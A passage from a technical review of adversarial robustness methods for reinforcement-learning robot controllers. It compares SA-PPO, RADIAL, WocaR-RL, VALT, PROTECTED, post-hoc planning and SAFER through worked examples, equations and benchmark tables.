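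Here $\mu_\theta$ is the mean torque and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the random part. For the single motor above, one state contributes 0.08, the same KL divergence as before. If we used the constant from the theorem, the penalty would far outweigh the reward and the robot would learn to ignore its sensors. In the 2020 experiments, $\kappa$ was instead chosen from six values between 0.003 and 1. Most later researchers also pick the weight by trial and error and keep it fixed, although Andam and colleagues adjust it during training.

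### How to bound a network's output

Computing the penalty means finding the largest change in action over all allowed readings, which for Walker2d fill a 17-dimensional box. Ordinary gradient search gets stuck if it starts from the true reading, because the change in action is at its minimum there and the gradient is zero. One remedy, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), adds random noise to the gradient steps. It finds a reading that causes a large change in action, though perhaps not the largest.

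Convex relaxation works from the other side and calculates a limit that no allowed reading can exceed. A tiny network with one input shows how. Let its output be

$$\mu(x)=\max(0,\,2x-0.5)+\max(0,\,0.5-x)$$

and let the true reading be 0.3, so that the action is also 0.3. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the adversary can show anything from 0.2 to 0.4. The simplest approach bounds each part separately. The first part then lies between 0 and 0.3 and the second between 0.1 and 0.3, so the action lies between 0.1 and 0.6. This is correct but far too wide, because the first part is large only when $x$ is high and the second only when $x$ is low.

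Convex relaxation keeps track of $x$. The first part bends at 0.25, so we replace it with two straight lines that enclose it over the allowed range, $2x-0.5$ from below and $1.5x-0.3$ from above. The second part is $0.5-x$ over this range. Adding the two parts shows that the action lies between $x$ and $0.5x+0.2$, and therefore between 0.2 and 0.4. The true range is 0.25 to 0.4. The method therefore proves that no allowed reading can move this action by more than 0.1, which is the exact maximum here.

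For a real policy network, software repeats the same calculation layer by layer, and the slack accumulates. This takes only a constant factor more computation than running the network once. Training pushes down an upper limit on the worst change at that state, so the true worst change cannot exceed that limit. The guarantee covers a single action and does not directly extend to the steps that follow.

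### What the penalty achieved in 2020

Zhang and colleagues compared SA-PPO, their penalised version of PPO, with ordinary PPO and with PPO that acted under attack for half of its training steps. The table gives the clean return and the lowest return across five attacks. The Humanoid robot has two legs and a state of 376 numbers.

| Robot | PPO | PPO, half of training under attack | SA-PPO with SGLD | SA-PPO with convex relaxation |
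|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 / 734 | 174 / 42 | 3,523 / 1,403 | 3,704 / 1,224 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 / 914 | −11 / −12 | 4,912 / 2,468 | 4,487 / 2,076 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 / 884 | 234 / 98 | 6,624 / 6,074 | 6,401 / 4,690 |

The case for clean data looked very strong on these figures. The penalty raised the attacked return on every robot and barely lowered the clean return, while training under attack ruined the policy. Because individual PPO runs vary a lot, Zhang and colleagues also trained each robot at least 15 times with and without the penalty, and the typical agent trained with it (SA-PPO) was still more robust.

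The comparison was less fair to training under attack than it looks. PPO's critic estimates how good a state is, so the attack used in training searched for the false reading with the critic's lowest value. As the same paper points out, that need not be the reading that leads to the worst action. A year later, Zhang and colleagues made training under attack work with ATLA, whose learned adversary is much stronger than the attacks used here. The attacked returns in the table therefore make the policies look more robust than they are.

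The early results on clean return have not held up everywhere either. The penalty raised clean return on Humanoid by over 1,000 points, and Zhang and colleagues suggested that a robust objective can help when the state is large and training is hard. They saw similar gains when they added the penalty to DDPG, an off-policy method that outputs a single action instead of a distribution. Its clean return on Walker2d rose from 1,870 to 4,540. But 1,870 is a poor score for that robot, and a penalty that helps when training goes badly may not help when it goes well. On HalfCheetah, the SA-PPO policy in the 2021 comparison earned about half the clean return of ordinary PPO.

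### Penalising only the changes that matter

A smoothness penalty treats all changes of action alike, so it penalises a policy even for swapping one torque for another that works equally well. RADIAL, a method that Oikarinen and colleagues published in 2021, takes the quality of the actions into account.

It relies on the advantage $A(s,a)$, which is the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ minus the policy's average return from that state. PPO already estimates this number. In its ordinary loss, PPO multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the new policy's probability of the action to the old policy's, so that good actions become more likely and bad ones less so. RADIAL uses the same loss but puts a worst-case probability into the ratio. As Andam and colleagues write it:

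$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{RADIAL}}=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[-\min\big(r^{wc}_tA_t,\ \text{clip}(r^{wc}_t,1\pm\epsilon_{\text{ppo}})A_t\big)\Big],\qquad r^{wc}_t=\frac{\pi^{wc}(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t|s_t)}$$

In this loss, $\epsilon_{\text{ppo}}$ is PPO's clipping range, not the attack budget. RADIAL computes $\pi^{wc}$ by convex relaxation. It uses the lowest probability that any allowed reading could give the action if the action was better than average, and the highest if it was worse.

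In the earlier example, a false reading could move the motor's mean torque by 0.2. Suppose the robot tried a torque 0.5 above the mean. A false reading could make that torque 0.62 or 1.38 times as likely as before. RADIAL therefore counts a torque that turned out 10 points better than average as only 6.2 points better, and one that turned out 10 points worse as 13.8 points worse. If the torque was exactly average, the change in likelihood adds no penalty, so the policy can remain sensitive to false readings where this does no harm.

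The advantage measures the effect of one altered action followed by normal behaviour, so RADIAL misses dangers that build up over several false readings. On the narrow bridge, a single false reading pushes the robot at most 10 cm off course, and the robot recovers once its readings are correct again. The effect on the advantage is therefore tiny, even though repeating the same false reading at every step puts the robot in the river.

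Andam and colleagues express this limit as an inequality. They show that

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^{wc})\le\frac{-1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\substack{s\sim d^\pi\\a\sim\pi^{wc}}}\big[A^\pi(s,a)\big]+\frac{2\gamma\max|A^\pi|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}\big[D_{TV}(\pi\|\pi^{wc})[s]\big]$$

The first term is RADIAL's loss without the clipping. It measures the harm that attacked actions do in the states of a clean run. The second is the smoothness penalty, which accounts for an attacked robot leaving those states. This helps explain why adding the SA penalty to RADIAL tends to improve it.

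Liang and colleagues tested RADIAL in their own comparison in 2022. Their clearest figures are for Atari games, where the agent chooses from a short list of actions. In the game BankHeist, RADIAL and the SA penalty both scored close to 1,200 without an attack. Under PA-AD, the strongest attack, RADIAL scored 508 and the SA penalty 489. In these tests RADIAL took 17 hours to train and the SA penalty 35, but RADIAL was not clearly better than the simpler penalty under that attack.

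### Looking further ahead with a pessimistic critic

WocaR-RL, the method of Liang and colleagues, tries to catch dangers that build up by using the worst-case critic $\underline Q$ described earlier. For a continuous action such as a torque, the method finds the worst action within the convex-relaxation bounds by 50 steps of gradient descent. The policy then minimises three losses together:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{RL}+\kappa_{wst}\mathcal{L}_{wst}+\kappa_{reg}\mathcal{L}_{reg},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{wst}=-\frac1N\sum_t\sum_a\pi(a|s_t)\,\underline Q(s_t,a)$$

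The ordinary loss $\mathcal{L}_{RL}$ favours actions with a high clean return, and $\mathcal{L}_{wst}$ favours actions that would still turn out well under attack. The last term is a smoothness penalty in which each state has its own weight,

$$w(s)=\max_{a_1}Q(s,a_1)-\min_{a_2}Q(s,a_2)$$

The weight is the difference between the best and worst that the agent can do from $s$. In the game Pong, it is high when the ball is close to the agent's paddle and low when the agent's actions make little difference. On a robot, the weighting makes the policy smoothest where a wrong torque would lose the most reward. When Liang and colleagues removed the weights on HalfCheetah, the policy became less robust.

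In the original experiments, WocaR-RL often earned the highest return under attack of all the methods compared, including those that trained against a learned adversary. Under the strongest attack on Walker2d, it kept 20% more reward than PA-ATLA with about half as many training steps. Its walker learned to keep its body low, which ought to help against any attack. To check whether the critic's estimates were realistic, Liang and colleagues compared them with the return the policy earned under PA-AD on Walker2d and Ant. The two rose and fell together but were on different scales, so the check supports the trend in the estimates but does not show that they were true lower limits.

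Later tests were less favourable. Nakanishi and colleagues retrained the PPO version with the published code in 2025 and attacked it with a larger set of adversaries. On Walker2d, its clean return was 4,579 and its worst return under attack was 3,791, the best worst-case result of the five PPO methods they tried. On Ant, its clean return was 5,501, but the worst attack reduced it to −637. WocaR-RL ran without memory while the others had it where their code allowed, so the comparison puts it at some disadvantage. Even so, its critic was meant to estimate the worst case and did not prevent the large loss on Ant.

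Nakanishi and colleagues also tried to adapt WocaR-RL to soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method that rewards the agent for keeping some randomness in its actions. Training began well on all four robots but collapsed as the researchers increased the attack budget in the loss. Tighter bounds on the network's output did not prevent the collapse. They suspect that the critic's estimates became increasingly pessimistic about false readings while the policy was never trained to respond to them.

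### VALT and the adversary hidden in the critic

Nakanishi and colleagues do without the extra trajectories that ATLA needs for its adversary. Their method is called virtual alternative training, or VALT. Since the adversary gains whatever the walker loses, its value for showing the reading $\tilde s$ in the true state $s$, with the walker's policy held fixed, is

$$Q_{adv}(s,\tilde s)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot|\tilde s)}\big[Q(s,a)\big]$$

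provided that $Q$ is the walker's value under that same adversary. The walker's critic therefore contains everything that the adversary needs. To find a harmful reading, the algorithm looks for one that leads the walker to an action its own critic rates badly.

VALT softens the adversary so that it does not always choose the single worst reading. In one version, called VALT-SOFT, the probability of a reading is proportional to

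$$p(\tilde s|s)\,\exp\!\big(-V(s,\tilde s)/\alpha\big)$$

where $p$ spreads its probability evenly over the allowed readings and $V(s,\tilde s)$ is the walker's value if it acts on $\tilde s$. Suppose that one false reading would leave the walker with 90 points and another with 100. With $\alpha=4$, the adversary picks the more harmful one about twelve times as often. With $\alpha=1{,}000$ it hardly distinguishes between them. A small network learns to produce readings with these probabilities, but it needs no critic or trajectories of its own. The other version, VALT-EPS, mixes evenly spread noise with a bad reading that it finds by two steps of gradient search.

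Both versions of VALT disturb the walker while it gathers data, although the symmetry argument doesn't require an attack at that stage and the word "virtual" might suggest there is none. VALT-SOFT lets its adversary alter the readings in half of the data collection, or in all of it on HalfCheetah. VALT-EPS uses random noise instead, because a gradient search at every step would take too long. VALT is therefore adversarial training in the strict sense, though the corruption in VALT-EPS is much milder than a learned attack.

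The table compares VALT with other SAC agents by clean return and lowest return under attack. The SAC agent with the SA penalty learns from benign data, while SAC-PPO alternates between training the agent and training an adversary.

| Robot | SAC | SAC with SA penalty | SAC-PPO | VALT-EPS | VALT-SOFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,199 / 2,979 | 3,237 / 2,947 | 3,359 / 3,198 | 3,297 / 3,212 | 3,228 / 2,986 |
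| Walker2d | 5,866 / 337 | 5,840 / 5,180 | 3,493 / 1,343 | 5,901 / 3,442 | 5,604 / 4,981 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,985 / −51 | 6,350 / 2,026 | 7,487 / 1,823 | 6,027 / 4,647 | 5,881 / 3,584 |
| Ant | 6,583 / −1,953 | 6,790 / 68 | 6,351 / −354 | 6,332 / 1,487 | 6,719 / 2,757 |

VALT has a clear advantage on HalfCheetah and Ant. On Walker2d, the plain penalty with benign data does better than both versions of VALT and barely lowers clean return. Hopper is a poor test of the methods because even ordinary SAC is hard to disturb there. Each entry is the median of eight training runs, and returns on Ant vary widely between episodes.

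### States that a clean walker never visits

Suppose a walker leans by at most five degrees in the clean data. An adversary who adds a degree of lean at each step can bring it to fifteen degrees in about ten steps. The training data contain no such state, so the smoothness penalty was never applied there, and the policy may react wildly to a small change in its reading. The theorem still holds because its constant is enormous, enough to cover the worst case outside the clean states. Once the trainer replaces that constant with a small tuned weight, the guarantee no longer holds, and the penalty only encourages smoothness at states in the training data.

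A pessimistic critic has a similar difficulty. It can pass the danger of a fall back to earlier states only if the data contain falls, or at least states close to one. The critic can learn to prefer the wide bridge to the narrow one without any attack, but only if the robot has accidentally fallen off the narrow one a few times. Such accidents may be common early in training, but they become rarer as the robot improves, and an on-policy method discards the data from the earlier ones.

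Nakanishi and colleagues tested this by training VALT-SOFT with different amounts of attacked data while keeping the worst-case calculation in the loss. The table again gives the clean return and the lowest return under attack. The Ant agents were also trained with the SA penalty.

| Share of data collected under attack | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,083 / 1,290 | 6,062 / 40 |
| Half | 7,782 / 2,660 | 6,719 / 2,757 |
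| All | 6,100 / 3,329 | 6,069 / 2,908 |

On HalfCheetah, a policy trained only on benign data runs much faster but loses far more under attack. Nakanishi and colleagues suggest that when the buffer is full of favourable states, the critic evaluates attacks only one step away from safety. On Ant, benign data bring no gain in clean return, and the policy is almost useless under attack despite the penalty. This is the best evidence against relying on benign data, because the method and the robot stay the same and only the data change.

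Some methods may not need corrupted data. In the same experiments, PPO with the SA penalty and a memory was trained on benign data and scored 3,196 points on Ant in its worst test, compared with 2,408 for ATLA, 2,700 for PA-ATLA and 2,757 for VALT-SOFT. PPO used more than three times as many steps as VALT-SOFT, and the two algorithms differ in too many other ways to say what made up for the missing attacks. But if clean runs left out the states that matter on Ant, this policy should have failed too.

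## The case against paying for robustness during training

Robust training usually produces a single policy that the robot uses all the time. If that policy always takes the wide bridge, the robot loses 10 points on every clear day to be safe in fog that may never come. Some researchers think this loss is too large. Others think the robot should be able to wait until it has seen the weather before choosing a bridge.

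### A robot that follows its operator

*Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) tested how much clean performance is lost to adversarial training on a four-wheeled carrier robot. An operator switches the robot on with a gesture, and it then follows them about a metre away. One network reads the gestures from camera images. Another turns a laser scan of 541 distances into one of seven commands, such as "forward" or "stay".

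To make the gesture network robust, they trained it on altered images. A quick gradient calculation finds the direction in which each pixel should change to increase the network's error, and the pixel then moves by up to $\epsilon$ steps on a scale of 256. For the laser network they used a stricter method, safety-domain training, which minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i}\mathcal L\big(y_i,f_\theta(x_i)\big)+\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_{j}\max_{\tilde x\in D_j}\mathcal L\big(z_j,f_\theta(\tilde x)\big)$$

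The first sum is the ordinary error on recorded scans. Each $D_j$ is a region of possible scans in which something is within 20 cm of the robot, and $z_j$ is any command that does not drive it forward. As with convex relaxation, training lowers an upper limit on the worst error, so a network with a low enough limit provably never drives into such an obstacle. At level 1, the rule against driving forward applies when three neighbouring laser beams detect something close, and at level 2 a single beam is enough. Level 3 also allows a wider range of readings on the other beams.

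| Network | Training | Validation accuracy | Result in seven test scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gesture | Ordinary | 98.4% | 2 misread gestures |
| Gesture | $\epsilon=1$ | 92.8% | 2 misread gestures |
| Gesture | $\epsilon=2$ | 71.9% | 18 misread gestures |
| Laser | Ordinary | 84.7% | 7 scenarios passed |
| Laser | Level 1 | 76.8% | 5 passed |
| Laser | Level 2 | 73.4% | 4 passed |
| Laser | Level 3 | 53.2% | 0 passed |

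An altered scan could make the ordinary laser network command "forward" with a large object 10 cm ahead. The safety-trained networks were immune to this, but the seven scenarios contained no attacks, so the last column reflects the full downside of robust training without its protection against attacks.

The study is more convincing about where the errors occur. At levels 1 and 2, the robot failed only while driving forward, close to the situations where the rule forbids driving forward. It could no longer get through a narrow hallway, although average accuracy had dropped by only eight points at level 1. Lechner and colleagues also prove that errors should be larger outside the safety regions than inside them, but the proof assumes much of this conclusion, namely that the network cannot fit the rest of its data as closely as it fits those regions.

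### Five remedies and 456 networks

A year later, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, trained 456 networks to see whether newer techniques had reduced the loss in clean performance. They tried larger networks, vision transformers, smoother activation functions, a stronger penalty on large weights, and adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which disturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs during training.

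In a driving task, networks learned to steer from recordings of a human driver and then drove in a simulator. Most ordinary networks completed all 200 runs in summer and winter, the seasons they had trained on, without leaving the road. No network trained with a large attack budget drove safely. Robust training also made driving much worse in autumn, a season none of the networks had trained on.

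The laser task gave a similar result. Ordinary networks reached 83 to 85% accuracy, while no safety-trained network reached the 80% that the robot seems to need. At level 2, making the network sixteen times larger recovered only about two percentage points.

The gesture results are harder to reconcile with the paper's conclusion. The table compares accuracy under attack with clean accuracy on a new set of images.

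| Gesture network | Training | Under attack | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Ordinary | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| ResNet50 | $\epsilon=2$ | 55.3% | 76.0% |
| Small vision transformer | Ordinary | 0.8% | 94.1% |
| Large vision transformer | Ordinary | 20.8% | 85.9% |
| Large vision transformer | $\epsilon=8$ with AWP | 89.7% | 88.9% |

Lechner and colleagues conclude that the loss of clean accuracy outweighs the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude. This cannot be a ratio of percentage points, because ResNet50 lost 17.5 points of clean accuracy and gained 53 points under attack. The large transformer with AWP was about five points below the best ordinary network in clean accuracy and almost 89 points above it under attack. Elsewhere the paper compares the accuracy lost to robust training with the few points that the remedies recover. That comparison fits the laser task better, although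 the loss there is several times the gain, not ten times. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile also depends on how often attacks happen, which neither study estimates.

The last row of the table suggested that larger networks might lose less clean reward when trained for robustness, and recent work supports this. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied large policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into the movements of a robot arm. The attack places a disruptive patch in both camera views. Training against such patches lowered clean success from 97.2% to 96.4% on one set of simulated tasks and from 93.2% to 92.6% on another. Success under attack rose from 22.2% to 96.2% on the first set and from 10.0% to 85.2% on the second. When the attacker designed new patches for the defended policies, success fell to 85.4% and 43.8%, so the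 training gave only partial protection.

### What carries over to reinforcement learning

All of these networks were trained by supervised learning. Nobody attacked a robot while it gathered the data, so strictly speaking this is training on benign data, although both papers call it adversarial. It resembles SA-PPO's smoothness penalty much more than ATLA's alternating training.

The sizes of the losses are therefore weak evidence about reinforcement learning. A network that copies a human driver cannot respond to fog by taking another bridge unless the driver did so, whereas an agent that learns from reward can. The warning about average scores also applies to reinforcement learning, because both kinds of policy act in a loop where one wrong command affects everything that follows.

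Some evidence against robust training comes from reinforcement learning itself. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* also reports tests on the simulated cars and drones that Liu and colleagues had trained to keep within safety limits. On Car-Circle, policies trained on corrupted data had safety costs between 0.1 and 15 under random noise, compared with 48 for the ordinary policy, but the paper's own attack raised their safety costs to between 65 and 72. On Drone-Run, one defended policy had a clean return of 553, less than half the ordinary policy's 1,137. These tests used a single trained policy for each defence and task, so the exact figures may not be typical.

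### Several policies instead of one

A robot that could find out whether it was in fog would not need a compromise between fog and clear weather. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, built a method called PROTECTED on this idea. It trains a small set of policies and chooses among them during deployment. Its aim is low regret, which is the reward the robot misses by not having used the best single policy from the start:

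$$\text{Regret}(T)=\max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[J(\pi\circ\nu_t)-J(\pi_t\circ\nu_t)\big]$$

Here $\nu_t$ is the attack in episode $t$ and $\pi_t$ is the policy that the robot used.

No efficient method can guarantee low regret if the comparison includes every possible policy. Suppose the adversary always shows a robot the same reading, and only one sequence of left and right turns leads to a reward. With 20 turns there are over a million sequences, and the robot can only guess unless it has a shortlist of policies to choose from.

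To decide what belongs on the list, PROTECTED uses the idea of dominance. A set of policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k$ dominates another policy $\pi$ if some fixed mixture of its members does at least as well against every allowed attack:

$$J(\pi\circ\nu)\le\sum_{i=1}^{k}\omega_i\,J(\pi_i\circ\nu)\quad\text{for every }\nu$$

The weights $\omega_i$ are the probabilities of using each member, and they must stay the same for all attacks. A policy is non-dominated if no mixture of the others passes this test. In the bridge example, the narrow bridge earns 100 points in clear weather and nothing in fog, while the wide one earns 90 in both, so neither dominates the other. A third policy that earned 94 in clear weather and 40 in fog would add nothing, because tossing a coin between the two bridges earns 95 and 45 on average. A policy that earned 97 and 60 would be worth keeping, because no mixture of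 the bridges matches it in both kinds of weather.

PROTECTED builds the set one policy at a time. To add a new one, it repeats three steps.

1. Find the existing policy that does best under the current attack.
2. Adjust the attack to widen the new policy's lead over that existing policy.
3. Improve the new policy with PPO while it is under this attack.

The adversary therefore looks for conditions in which the new policy would be most useful, not just ways to make it fail. If the set contains only the narrow-bridge policy, the new policy would help most in fog, where taking the wide bridge earns 90 more points.

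PROTECTED avoids the compromise between clean reward and robustness, but it still trains on corrupted data. Training a set of five policies takes three times as many steps as training the first policy alone.

### Choosing while the robot works

During deployment, PROTECTED treats the choice of policy as a bandit problem, in which it observes only the reward of the policy it chose. All policies start with equal weight. Before each episode, the algorithm draws a policy at random according to the weights. Afterwards, it divides the reward by the probability of having drawn that policy and adds the result to the policy's running total. If a policy had a 20% chance of being drawn and earned 3,000 points, its total rises by 15,000, which makes up for the episodes in which the robot did not try it. Policies with higher totals get exponentially larger weights.

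The table gives the return with no attack, under random noise, and under PA-AD, the strongest attack in most of these tests. PROTECTED selected from a set of five policies.

| Robot | PA-ATLA | WocaR-RL | PROTECTED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,449 / 3,325 / 2,521 | 3,616 / 3,633 / 2,579 | 3,652 / 3,653 / 2,896 |
| Walker2d | 4,178 / 4,129 / 2,248 | 4,156 / 4,244 / 2,722 | 6,319 / 6,309 / 5,803 |
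| HalfCheetah | 6,289 / 6,215 / 3,840 | 6,032 / 5,969 / 4,269 | 7,095 / 6,297 / 4,411 |
| Ant | 5,469 / 5,496 / 2,986 | 5,596 / 5,558 / 3,164 | 5,769 / 5,630 / 4,312 |

PROTECTED has the highest return in every column, and its clean return matches or beats that of the ordinary PPO agents in the earlier comparisons. On HalfCheetah, it avoids almost all of the loss in clean return seen with the other robust methods. On Walker2d, it earns about 1,800 points more than ordinary PPO. Avoiding a compromise between clean return and robustness can't explain that gap, because ordinary PPO doesn't make one either. Liu, Deng and colleagues suggest that other methods often get stuck on a mediocre solution, and that looking for policies that behave differently helps to escape it.

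Most of PROTECTED's gain on Walker2d came from training rather than from the selector. When the selector chose among already trained ATLA, PA-ATLA and WocaR-RL policies, the return under PA-AD was 3,158, far below PROTECTED's 5,803. The attacked returns may also be too high, because they come from the strongest of only 108 trained adversaries, and Andam and colleagues later used far more.

A selector has to try poor policies to learn that they are poor. In the experiments it took up to 800 episodes to settle on the best one. The returns in the table are averages over 50 episodes, so they presumably exclude this period. The theoretical guarantee is weak for the early episodes. With five policies, it limits the average loss after 800 episodes only to about a fifth of the highest possible return, and lowering that limit to 1% would take some 320,000 episodes.

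In practice the loss was smaller. When the researchers switched PA-AD on and off during tests on Ant, PROTECTED still had a higher average return than PA-ATLA and WocaR-RL. But the selector changes policy only between episodes, so it cannot react to an attack that begins mid-episode. It also needs the true reward. A simulator supplies this, but a real robot may have to estimate its speed, and so its reward, from sensors that the adversary is falsifying.

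### Adding robustness after training

*Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) leaves training unchanged. The agent learns with ordinary model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), which also trains networks to predict the next state and reward. After training, the networks stay fixed, and the method changes only how the agent chooses its actions.

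At each step, the agent starts from the action its policy suggests and uses the learned model to look ahead. Whenever the model predicts a next state $\bar s'$, the planner replaces it with the worst state nearby:

$$s'=\arg\min_{\|s-\bar s'\|\le d}V(s)$$

If the model predicts that Hopper will lean forward slightly, the planner may assume a slightly larger lean and look for an action that still works well. The agent has several copies of the model, and the planner stops looking ahead when their predictions differ too much. Without this check, the method did worse than the original agent in a test on Reacher, a simulated arm.

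The tests covered changes in torso mass and friction for Hopper, and in joint damping and gear ratio for Reacher. The planner reduced the loss of return in every test, including when two properties changed at once. Herremans and colleagues did not test false readings, and the method gives no obvious protection against them, because the planner starts from the robot's estimate of its state, even if that estimate is wrong.

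Training does not reduce clean reward here, since the original policy is still available, but using the planner can. Herremans and colleagues plot returns without stating the average clean loss, but their tuning procedure shows that the trade-off remains. They increased $d$ until performance in the unchanged simulator collapsed, then made the planner stop earlier to restore it. The advantage is that an engineer can set this balance after training or switch the planner off.

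The planner also takes time. Looking 20 steps ahead on Hopper took 0.09 to 0.15 seconds per action on the graphics processors tested, and the robustness tests looked 40 steps ahead. Other defences that work only during deployment can do more harm than good. In the benchmark *RoAd-RL* (2026), a filter for unusual readings and an attack detector badly hurt the performance of a simulated highway driver that had been largely robust without them.

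### Attacks that leave no time to adapt

Advocates of robust training can reply that a selector learns from failures, and some failures are unrecoverable. After a clear summer, the selector will have settled on the narrow bridge. On the first foggy day, the robot goes into the river and may never get a second crossing to learn from. The selector could start with the wide bridge and switch only when the weather seemed safe, but it would give up clean reward for as long as it remained cautious.

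Even an attack that does no permanent damage can leave very little time to respond. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) attacked a simulated robot arm's cameras with a patch, then removed it to see whether the arm could still finish its task. After two seconds of attack, the arm finished in only 36.2% of episodes, compared with 89.9% after random errors of the same size. The attack had steered the arm into states from which an ordinary policy usually could not recover.

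With the patch still in view, switching to a backup policy trained on states that attacks had produced raised success from 7.7% to 47.4% when the switch came 0.4 seconds after the attack took effect. Longer delays made the switch much less useful, so a selector that waits for the end of an episode would be far too late. The backup's success suggests that training on the states an attack creates helps, but the experiment does not show that robust training would have prevented the failures, since the original policy had not been trained for robustness.

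Robust training may also reduce clean performance less than the doubters assume. Schott and colleagues report that adjusting the strength of the attack during training preserved clean performance. Zhang, Yang and colleagues found that robustness learned on some tasks can be reused on others. They combined the changes that robust training had made to the vision networks of two policies and added the result to policies for new tasks. Clean success stayed at 97.2% on one set of tasks and fell from 93.2% to 92.4% on the other, while success under attack rose to 95.4% and 79.4%. On a physical robot arm facing printed patches, the method raised average success from 20.3% to only 45.8%.

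## Whether attacking the agent during training is riskier and more expensive

Robust training also has drawbacks before the policy is put to use. In 2022, Liu and colleagues trained simulated cars, drones and walking robots under attack with ADV-PPOL. Among the limitations of their method, they noted that attacking an agent while it gathers data could be expensive in the real world and that training might be unstable on complicated problems. A year later, Liu and colleagues put the first concern more strongly, writing that such attacks could be "expensive or prohibitively dangerous" in many applications.

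These warnings combine three claims: that attacked robots cause physical harm, that training under attack needs more interaction with the environment, and that it makes learning unstable. Each could be true without the others. For example, a simulated walker might need twice as many steps to train under attack, but it wouldn't hurt anybody.

### The accident that training should prevent

If engineers used ADV-PPOL's method to train a self-driving car to cope with corrupted camera images, they would have to corrupt the images while the car was driving. A good adversary makes the car do something dangerous so that it learns what to avoid. Liu and colleagues point out that on a real road this could lead to a catastrophic accident, while recordings of ordinary driving are much easier to get.

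In their Ant-Run simulations, the robot's safety cost rises by 1 at every step for each boundary or speed limit it breaks. A robot trained without any defence had a cost of 0.85 over a 200-step episode, and false readings chosen to raise its reward (the MR attack) increased that to 165. A real machine would have gone from almost never breaking a limit to breaking one for much of the run.

An attacked training run would probably be less dangerous than that. ADV-PPOL's attack budget grows gradually, and a finished ADV-PPOL robot had a cost of only 1.3 under the same attack. Most of the damage would come partway through training, when the attack is already strong and the policy has not yet learned to withstand it.

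The attacks on the small wheeled robot showed that false readings can push real machines off course, though the robot had already finished training. The tests show what an attacked training run might look like, but we can't estimate from them how many accidents a whole course of training would involve.

### How SAFER keeps the attack away from the car

In 2023 Liu and colleagues proposed SAFER, short for robust variational off-policy learning. A car trained with SAFER drives on true readings and stores what happens in a buffer. Training then alternates between an E-step, which computes which actions would be good in the recorded states, and an M-step, which trains the policy to choose those actions even when its readings are false.

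In the E-step, two critics estimate the long-run reward $Q_r$ and the long-run safety cost $Q_c$ from the buffer. The algorithm then looks for an action distribution $q$ that solves

$$\max_q\ \mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim q(\cdot|s)}\big[Q_r(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim q(\cdot|s)}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big]\le\kappa,\quad \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}})\big]\le\delta$$

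where $s$ ranges over the recorded states and $\kappa$ is the safety limit. The limit $\delta$ keeps $q$ close to the current policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The problem is convex, which means that a search cannot get stuck on a second-best answer, and the solution has a simple form:

$$q^*(a|s)=\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)}{Z(s)}\exp\Big(\frac{Q_r(s,a)-\lambda\,Q_c(s,a)}{\eta}\Big)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of safety cost, $\eta$ controls how strongly $q^*$ favours the best actions, and $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The algorithm only has to search for $\lambda$ and $\eta$. It then applies the formula to 32 or 64 sampled actions in each state.

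Suppose the car is near the edge of the safe region and the current policy is equally likely to steer outward or inward. Steering outward would bring a long-run reward of 100 and a safety cost of 4, and steering inward a reward of 90 and no safety cost. With $\lambda=5$ and $\eta=5$, the two actions score 80 and 90, so $q^*$ makes steering inward about 7.4 times as likely as steering outward. With $\lambda=0$, steering outward would be about 7.4 times as likely as steering inward.

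The M-step fits the policy network to $q^*$ by supervised learning. For each recorded state, a search finds the false reading $\nu(s)$ that would lead the policy to the action with the highest safety cost (the MC attack). The network's parameters $\theta$ then maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim q^*(\cdot|s)}\big[\log\pi_\theta(a|s)+\log\pi_\theta(a|\nu(s))\big]$$

subject to

$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|s))\big]\le\xi,\qquad \mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|\nu(s)))\big]\le\tilde\xi$$

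The term with $s$ rewards the policy for choosing good actions on true readings, and the term with $\nu(s)$ rewards it for choosing the same actions on false ones. In the example, the most harmful reading might show the car further from the edge than it is, and the policy learns to steer inward on that reading too. The false reading is used only in the calculation, so the car never drives in response to it.

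A smoothness penalty only discourages the policy from acting differently on the two readings, while SAFER also supplies the action the policy should take. When Liu and colleagues removed the term with $\nu(s)$ and kept only the limits on change, the average reward on Ant-Run fell from 522 to 179. Removing the limit $\tilde\xi$ instead raised the average safety cost on Car-Circle from 0.14 to 23.5.

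The agent also has to keep training on true readings. Policies that behave differently on true readings can behave identically under an attack, so training on false readings alone does not determine how the car should drive when its readings are true. Removing the part of the M-step that uses true readings cut the average reward on Car-Circle from 302 to 11.

### Safe under attack, and fewer violations on the way

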